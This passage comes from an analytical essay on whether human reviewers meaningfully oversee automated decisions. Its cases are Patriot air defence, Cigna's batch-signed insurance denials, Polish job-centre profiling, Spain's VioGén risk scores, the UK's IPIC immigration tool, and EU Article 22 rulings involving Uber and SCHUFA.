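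He makes two arguments against the short veto. First, time pressure strengthens automation bias and leaves no room for doubt. Second, an attack that proceeds unless someone objects undermines the presumption in the laws of war that favours protecting civilians. The second argument applies even when the operator is alert and has plenty of time, because the attack still goes ahead by default if the operator faints or the connection fails, and nobody can undo it.

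Sharkey cites the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as examples of what happens when people have little time to veto an attack, but neither is a clear case of someone trying to veto a shot and running out of time. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case seem to have fired by hand, and the director in the F/A-18 case did not realise that anything was about to fire. Hurry and trust in the software did contribute to both shootdowns.

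### The case for firing by default

In missile defence, failing to fire can also have irreversible consequences. In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles killed anyone or did any damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports automatic fire against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together. If twenty arrived within two minutes, an officer who had to approve every shot would have six seconds for each.

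A simple calculation shows when firing by default makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *M* the harm if a real missile gets through, and *F* the harm from firing at something friendly. Assuming that the interceptor works, firing does less expected harm than holding when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missile that gets through would kill twenty people and a mistaken shot would kill two, a commander with no time to learn more should fire when *p*, the probability that the missile is real, is above 2/22, or about 9 percent. This holds even when the track is probably false. If the screens show ten false missiles for every real one, *p* is also about 9 percent, and firing is no better than holding. Checking the target's speed could push *p* close to 0 or 1, so a pause is very valuable whenever the missile is far enough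 away to allow one. The battery in the south apparently had time for that pause, but the battery under the supposed missile did not.

Requiring human approval for every shot can fail too. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot in time, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. As it happened, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

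Both kinds of error happened in Kuwait in the early days of the 2026 war with Iran. An Iranian drone got past US defences and killed six soldiers, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Neither article establishes whether an operator had time to change the outcome.

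None of this justifies a twenty-second review of names on a list. A Patriot crew has little time because the incoming missile is fast, whereas the army decides how long its officers spend on a suspect who is at home. A longer review would take more staff time and miss some opportunities to strike. An army may care a great deal about both, but a Patriot crew that delays risks letting a missile land on its own soldiers.

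US policy partly reflects this difference. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts some supervised defences against very fast or saturation attacks from the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons need. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. Hawley says an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence was never clearly defined, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it.

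Countries have discussed "meaningful human control" at UN weapons talks since 2014. Sharkey's proposed conditions for it include full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. A Lavender officer who has twenty seconds and only a name would not meet these conditions, and neither would a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile seconds from impact. The army could fix the officer's problem by allowing more time and giving access to the target's file, but the crew could not meet the conditions without letting the missile land.

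## Cigna: doctors who signed insurance denials in batches

In March 2023, the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused to pay. By comparison, the Lavender officer spent about twenty seconds on each name. The Cigna investigation draws on internal company documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

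### How PxDx worked

After a test, a patient's doctor sends the insurer a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses that justified certain procedures, and its software compared each bill with the list. The company called this PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in groups. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

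The software proposed denials, so a doctor who refused to sign one would have been siding with the patient. Cigna said in court that doctors approved a denial if they agreed with it, which implies that they could refuse. The published figures count only denials, so we can't tell how often a doctor disagreed.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his bones hurt and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month the following year.

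### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

In January and February 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx. At 1.2 seconds each, those denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Three medical directors issued most of them. According to Cigna's monthly scorecards, one denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and the third more than 63,000.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but gives no other figure. A separate estimate comes from the scorecards, which list 121,000 claims for one doctor in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days. A doctor working eight hours a day and doing nothing except PxDx would have had an average of 9.5 seconds per claim. Unless the scorecard is also wrong, that doctor's true average was almost certainly below ten seconds.

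Doctors could have opened and carefully reviewed some files and still averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. Clearing 50 claims in ten seconds takes 0.2 seconds per claim. If doctors handled 299,000 claims at that speed and spent five minutes on each of another 1,000, they would average 1.2 seconds. But careful reviews must have been rare, because only 1,200 five-minute reviews would fit into the total of 100 hours, even if the other claims had taken no time.

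If the list is sound and the diagnosis code is right, a denial that took a fifth of a second is as correct as one that took an hour. But a doctor working at that speed can't notice an exception, such as a patient whose symptoms justified a test although the code on the bill did not. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims also lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

### What the signature was for

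In many states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise. The doctor's signature on a denial was supposed to certify that the doctor had done so and judged the treatment unnecessary for that patient.

Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were rubber-stamping the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. Some Cigna executives also thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", according to a former official who helped conceive it, but the company's lawyers approved it.

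A conventional denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna often paid small claims because that was cheaper than denying them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it added the test. A conventional review would probably have cost more than $135. That expense had protected patients with small claims, and batch signing removed the protection.

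### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) objected in a July press release to "media misrepresentations" of the process. In a longer statement, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and reviews claims after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Cigna pays 94 percent of the claims automatically, and the denials make up less than 1 percent of all claims it receives. After a denial, the patient's doctor can resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code or appeal. Providers in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for what Cigna refuses to pay. Cigna adds that Medicare uses similar checks, that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans.

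Most of this is compatible with the investigation. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 percent, the software handled about five million claims in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. But no doctor needed to look at the 94 percent, so that figure isn't evidence of how carefully doctors reviewed the rest.

PxDx denied payment for tests patients had already had, so Cigna is right that it did not stop them from getting those tests. A denial could still leave the patient with the bill, as it did van Terheyden, and Cigna acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs" in its presentation on the nerve test. Resubmitting the claim helps when the doctor entered the wrong code, but not when the code was accurate and the list did not account for the patient's circumstances.

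The comparison with Medicare is weaker. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded bills but does not deny payment on medical grounds. Cigna told patients that their care was medically unnecessary, which is the kind of judgement states require a doctor to make.

Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and boosted Cigna's profits. Both may be partly true, because Cigna insures some plans itself and only administers others.

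Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. Its simplicity makes the doctor's part more important, because the software could not check anything beyond the codes.

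According to the *Joint Scheduling Report*, medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before agreeing to a denial. No one can read that much in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who had memorized the policy could perhaps confirm a code mismatch that fast, but the software had already done that.

### What appeals can correct

Because the dispute is about money, a patient can still succeed by appealing after the denial. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed because, as a second Cigna doctor wrote, his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it would be hard to document one without a test. He then used his plan's right to an outside review, and seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that it had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid.

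Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals against American health insurers in general may be even rarer. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) cites a finding by the health research group KFF that patients appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of 49 million denials in 2021.

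Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed 5 percent of the wrong ones. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would correct 1,500 and leave 28,500 in place. Patients with good cases may appeal more often, but the rate would have to be many times higher than 5 percent for appeals to make up for a missing review.

Cigna told the court that its medical directors "can and would overturn" denials when they saw evidence that the care was necessary. It has not published how often they did so for PxDx. A high reversal rate would be hard to interpret, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

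A low appeal rate is equally poor evidence that the denials were right. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check". Paying a bill of a few hundred dollars may be sensible even for someone who would win an appeal. A more innocent explanation is that patients whose in-network provider never bills them have no reason to appeal.

### The lawsuits

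Cigna members sued the company in July 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided which of their claims could proceed. A judge at this stage takes the allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The members' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors had used the software. Judge Dale Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He also treated the alleged 1.2 seconds as evidence that the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm.

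Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed the other claims of three of the six plaintiffs, after Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills and the three offered no evidence that it had. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions more than whether they were right, and one possible remedy is an order to change the process.

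A fourth plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the two who remain, only one still has a claim under California law, because Drozd dismissed the other's as filed too late. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other affected members. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

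A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), shares documents and witnesses with the California case. If Cigna logged which files its doctors opened and for how long, the lawyers in these cases could find out how much individual reviews differed from the 1.2-second average.

### Would newer laws have stopped it?

Before California's legislature took up AI, state law already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The rule specifies who must decide but not how, so Cigna could argue that a doctor's signature satisfied it.

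Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable" and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers reviews after treatment. It also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would not avoid it by objecting to the word "algorithm".

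A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds without seeing a patient record can't have considered anyone's circumstances. The practice former employees describe would therefore break the new rule much more clearly than the old one. But the law sets no minimum time, and an insurer could argue that a routine vitamin D test requires very little history. It might also relabel its denials as coding errors, which need no medical judgement. The state can inspect the software and fine insurers, but to catch batch signing it would also need to check which records the doctors opened.

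Arizona and Texas have since passed comparable laws. Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) rules out signing in batches most directly, because it requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". Under that law, Cigna could have argued, as it did in California, that the software only flagged claims and the doctors decided, but the word "partly" makes that argument harder.

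Compliance would also have made denials more expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for 78 doctors. An insurer facing that expense would probably go back to paying many of the smaller claims without review, as Cigna did before PxDx.

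## Officials in Poland, Spain and Britain: how often they overrule the software

Cigna has not published how often its doctors refused to sign a denial, but comparable figures exist for some public bodies. Polish job centre staff reportedly changed the software's result in 0.58 percent of cases, and Spanish police officers kept their software's result in about 95 percent. Such low override rates may mean that the software makes the decisions, as critics conclude, or that it is usually correct. The British Home Office, which uses software to prioritise immigration enforcement cases, does not appear to have published an override rate.

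### Poland: three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer tool to measure how employable people were and decide what help to offer them, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). Staff interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists on a computer. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 permitted answers, according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*. The software turned the answers into a score and assigned each person one of three profiles based on it. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

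People in profile III had less chance of getting help. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, adds that profiling excluded many people from job-market programmes and denied them a right of appeal.

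Staff could change a profile, but reportedly did so for only 0.58 percent of people, or about six in every thousand. This figure is less well documented than the others here. If it is right, staff can't have corrected much. About 330 of every thousand people were in profile III, and about 324 would have stayed there even if all six changes had moved someone out of it.

AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. A clerk who finds the tool useless may still think most of its profiles are accurate, or may not bother to correct a label that seems meaningless. But the job centres' answers make it hard to interpret the low override rate as trust in the software.

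Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended a right to appeal against the profile. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government later scrapped the system.

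### Spain: VioGén's risk scores

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, a police officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions in a system called VioGén. The questions cover topics including weapons, money problems and controlling behaviour, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The software produces a risk level, and the officer chooses from the protection measures for that level. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly.

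AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* explains that police officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater. It cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by a Spanish foundation, gives the same percentage and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The two reports may be relying on the same study, so their agreement is weak confirmation of the figure.

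Officers may also have more influence than the 95 percent figure suggests, because they enter the answers that produce the score. When the right answer is unclear, an officer who is worried about a woman can choose the one that raises her risk level, and an officer who doesn't believe her can choose the one that lowers it. Neither choice is recorded as an override. Polish staff could do something similar when they chose among the 22 obstacles to work.

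Police in Madrid accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid in 2022, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he killed her. Raising the score could have given her more protection, although nobody can know whether it would have saved her.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, records that 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a review of 98 of the killings, 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low risk. Judging the software's accuracy also requires knowing how many of all the women assessed got such scores. Suppose 90 percent did. The other 10 percent would then account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in that group would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as a woman with a low score. The software would be identifying women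 in greater danger, even though it gave low scores to more than half of the victims.

Police protection further complicates the comparison because, if it works, it prevents some killings among the women with high scores and makes the scores look less accurate than they were. The Star reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. To judge the officers, we would need to know in how many of the 55 cases they had information at the time that should have led them to raise the score, which the totals can't show but the case files might.

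Only 35 percent of the women know their score, according to Eticas, so most would struggle to point out a mistake themselves. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, so Eticas reverse-engineered the system from outside with a foundation that supports abused women. Spanish police were still relying on VioGén in 2024.

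### Britain: which immigration case comes next

The British tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies rules written by Home Office staff to immigration records. It recommends which action a caseworker should consider next and returns the results in order of priority. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The fullest official description is in *Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office told the regulator that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger anything by itself, because staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system.

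On this account, an action recommended by IPIC goes ahead only if a caseworker agrees, so a caseworker's refusal should block it. The ICO accepted this description, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could redact documents about the tool and did not test how caseworkers use it. The Home Office also checks a random sample of the data and rules every year. These checks may reveal faulty rules, but they provide little evidence of whether the people reviewing the recommendations notice errors.

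The Home Office says IPIC only prioritises cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. It defended an earlier visa tool in much the same way, saying the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). That tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined those rated high risk more closely. The department stopped using it in August 2020, before a legal challenge reached court.

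The software's choice of which cases to send for review can affect results even if caseworkers never make a mistake. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and enforcement would be justified against 100 people in each. The software picks 400 people at random from the first group and 200 from the second for caseworkers to review. Caseworkers who make no mistakes will act against about 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second. They can reject any case on the list, but they can't change who is on it. We don't know whether IPIC has such a skew, because the Home Office has redacted details of its criteria, arguing that people could use them to evade enforcement.

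IPIC has operated since 2019 or 2020. In 2024 the Home Office was using it for removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024). Critics told the paper that caseworkers might rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations. In August 2025, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* asked the ICO to look at how IPIC and a second tool process migrants' data. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, October 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools the immigration system was trialling or using.

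### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Critics have also reported that a caseworker must write a reason to reject an IPIC recommendation but can accept one without explanation. The Home Office's statements to the ICO do not settle this, because a department can encourage rejections and set no targets but still make rejecting more work than accepting. The user guides should show what the screen asks for, but the Home Office redacted parts of them before release.

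Such a rule can fix the outcome without taking away anyone's power to change it. Suppose a caseworker would spend up to five minutes to correct a recommendation that was certainly wrong. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it is wrong, correcting it is worth half as much, or two and a half minutes. In general, the caseworker will reject a recommendation only if

probability that it is wrong > extra minutes needed to reject ÷ minutes a certain correction is worth

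If rejecting takes 30 seconds longer than accepting, the caseworker rejects any recommendation with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If writing the reason for a rejection takes four minutes, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and the caseworker accepts most doubtful recommendations. At six minutes, the caseworker accepts everything, including recommendations that are obviously wrong. In all three cases, the reject button works and the caseworker has the same training and authority.

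Real caseworkers don't calculate like this, and many would stay late to stop a removal they thought was wrong. But a caseworker with a queue to clear will feel pressure to accept the software's recommendation in every doubtful case.

Requiring staff to explain why they rejected the software's result discourages arbitrary rejections and helps the people who maintain the rules see what went wrong. Requiring a reason for acceptances too would remove the difference in effort, though staff would probably paste in stock phrases. It would be less work to offer a short menu of reasons for rejecting and require a full written explanation only for a random sample of acceptances and rejections. The department could also measure the difference in effort by timing how long staff take to complete the steps for each choice.

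### What six changes in a thousand can mean

Even if accepting and rejecting take equal effort, very different reviewers can have the same override rate, as the two loan officers did. Each of these reviewers changes six cases in 1,000, which is about the Polish rate:

| Reviewer | Software errors | Errors corrected | Sound results spoiled | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
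| Perfect | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Careless | 100 | 6 | 0 | 6% | 94 |
| Harmful | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 12 |

If *r* is the software's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

override rate = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

The override rate depends on three unknowns, so we can't work out any of them from the rate alone. The Spanish rate of about 5 percent is almost nine times the Polish one, but this doesn't show that Spanish police are more careful than Polish clerks, because the Spanish software may have been wrong more often.

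The job centre could tell the perfect reviewer from the careless one by rechecking only 100 of the 994 unchanged files, chosen at random. An experienced colleague would decide them again without seeing the software's result. The colleague would find no errors if the reviewer was perfect but should find nine or ten if the reviewer was careless, in which case the chance of finding none would be well under one in ten thousand. Rechecking the six changed files as well would expose the harmful reviewer.

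Two competent people will disagree about some files, so a third should decide part of the sample to show how much disagreement is normal. It would also help to plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Logs of which files a reviewer opened could explain a poor result, but they can't replace the recheck, since someone can read a file for ten minutes and still miss the mistake.

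The recheck is harder to interpret for VioGén, because a second officer can judge whether the answers match the woman's statement but not whether her partner will attack her. Waiting to see whether he does doesn't fully solve the problem, because the protection she gets may change the outcome.

### When overriding makes things worse

Bail decisions pose a similar problem because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out what that person would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) dealt with this by comparing American judges who received cases more or less at random. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90 percent of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the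 algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Wagner's criterion that reviewers should regularly use their authority to change decisions has a serious problem, because reviewers can meet it while making decisions worse. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a manager who wants to see more independence tells a reviewer to overturn 50. If the reviewer picks them at random, about five will be errors and 45 will be sound. The override rate rises from zero to 5 percent, which looks healthier, but the number of errors rises from 100 to about 140.

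The study's algorithm predicts only misconduct before trial, but a judge may reasonably also consider what jail would do to a defendant's children. Some overrides that count as mistakes in the study may therefore be defensible. This is a weak defense of judges whose overrides look random, because a judge who consistently pursued another goal would probably show a pattern.

The result is also no reason for Spanish police to leave VioGén's scores alone. When both kinds of error in a yes-or-no decision are equally bad, an override has to be right more than half the time to be worthwhile. But raising a woman's risk score mostly takes up police time, while failing to raise it may lead to her death. If the benefit of protecting a woman who needs it is 19 times the loss from protecting one who doesn't, an officer should raise the score whenever the chance that she needs protection is above 1 in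 20. An officer who followed that rule could be making the right decisions even if most of the overrides turned out to be unnecessary.

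## Uber drivers and a German credit score: how European law tests the human reviewer

Polish clerks and Spanish police officers were allowed to overrule their software, but critics doubted that they often did. Their actual involvement can matter under European data protection law, because some protections for the affected person apply only if no human took a real part in the decision. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how to tell whether a reviewer's part is real.

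### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 in principle bans such decisions, even if nobody invokes the right.

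An organisation may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to step in. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

The ban and these safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so neither applies if an employee takes a real part in the decision. Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts a year and has an employee spend one minute confirming each closure. If a court accepted those clicks as human involvement, the company would avoid Article 22 with about 17 hours of work a year. Its customers would be worse off than if no human had touched their files, because they would lose the right to ask for human intervention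 afterwards.

In discussing quasi-automation, Wagner worried that organisations would add a powerless person for this reason. European regulators anticipated this in their guidelines, which state that the controller (the organisation responsible for using the data) "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, quotes these guidelines in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), but admits that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

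### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, told them the decision was final, and given only one of them any details of the allegation.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. In its account, which BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* summarises, software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, both were supposed to look beyond the software's information for other facts that could confirm or rule out fraud.

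A lower court had accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers did not contest it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court had not examined the team's work, so its ruling is weak evidence that Uber's review was real.

On appeal the drivers did contest Uber's account, and Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team in Kraków had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. In April 2023 the court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the three dismissals as solely automated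 and found that Uber had breached Article 22.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

It is sensible to check whether the reviewer talked to the driver. If software flags a long detour as an attempt to inflate the fare, the driver may know that the road was closed, but a reviewer in another country who sees only the route and the fare has little more information than the software had. The doctors at Cigna had a similar problem when they saw mismatched codes but no patient record.

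But interviewing drivers doesn't prove that the team could overrule the software. An employee could listen to every driver and still confirm every flag, because the manager expects it or because the team has no authority to clear anyone. Uber's best evidence would have been cases in which the software flagged a driver and the team kept the account open. Even one well-documented case would have shown that the team could do this, but finding out how many innocent drivers it failed to clear would require rechecking the flags it confirmed.

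The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to refuse any explanation of the automated decisions. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation it owed them. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

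### The fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, says the fine covers temporary driver deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and that the Dutch regulator says Uber has since stopped it.

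Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber argues that the small number is a reason to reduce the fine. So few cases would probably also have taken little time to review properly. At an hour per driver, one employee could have reviewed all 126 in just over three working weeks.

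The temporary suspensions are harder to assess because there is no published count. Uber says they were usually brief and that it did not make any fraud suspension permanent without human review. If that is right, a reviewer could still save the driver's account but could not prevent the suspension or the loss of income during the days spent waiting, because the software had already acted.

Uber's software makes some decisions too often for anyone to approve each one. In a separate class action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Article 22 also covers the software that assigns rides and sets drivers' pay for each one. If a court agrees, Uber could not realistically have a person click "confirm" on every ride, so it would have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions or change the system.

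### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the same company supplied the software and the reviewers, but with credit scores, one company runs the software and another makes the decision. SCHUFA is a private German firm that estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to banks and other businesses.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

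If that were the whole answer, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The court said a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act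 on it.

Under the ruling, if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the decision is made when SCHUFA's software produces the score, even if a loan officer later signs the refusal. Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI (2023), thinks the same reasoning applies to many AI systems that prepare decisions for people. It notes that businesses rely heavily on SCHUFA's scores without being able to check them.

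"Draws strongly" has no number attached, but we can say what such a number would measure. It would be the difference the score makes to the same application:

influence of the score = P(refusal given a low score) − P(refusal given a high score), all else equal

Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores and 15 of every 100 with high ones. The 80-point gap probably overstates the score's influence, because people with low scores may also have low incomes, which the bank checks separately. If the bank's officers reviewed the low scorers' files with high scores substituted and still refused 60 of every 100, the low score would account for only 35 of the 95 refusals. The bank would still be refusing low scorers "in almost all cases", so that phrase is a rough guide to the score's influence, for much the same reason that a low override rate is a rough guide to carelessness.

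### Does this stretch the word "decision"?

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the outcome but points out that it awkwardly makes a score's legal status depend on how the buyer uses it. SCHUFA could sell the same score to two banks, one that rejects everyone below a threshold and another that treats the score as one factor among several. The score would count as a decision only at the first bank, although SCHUFA did the same thing both times. SCHUFA must also tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the result.

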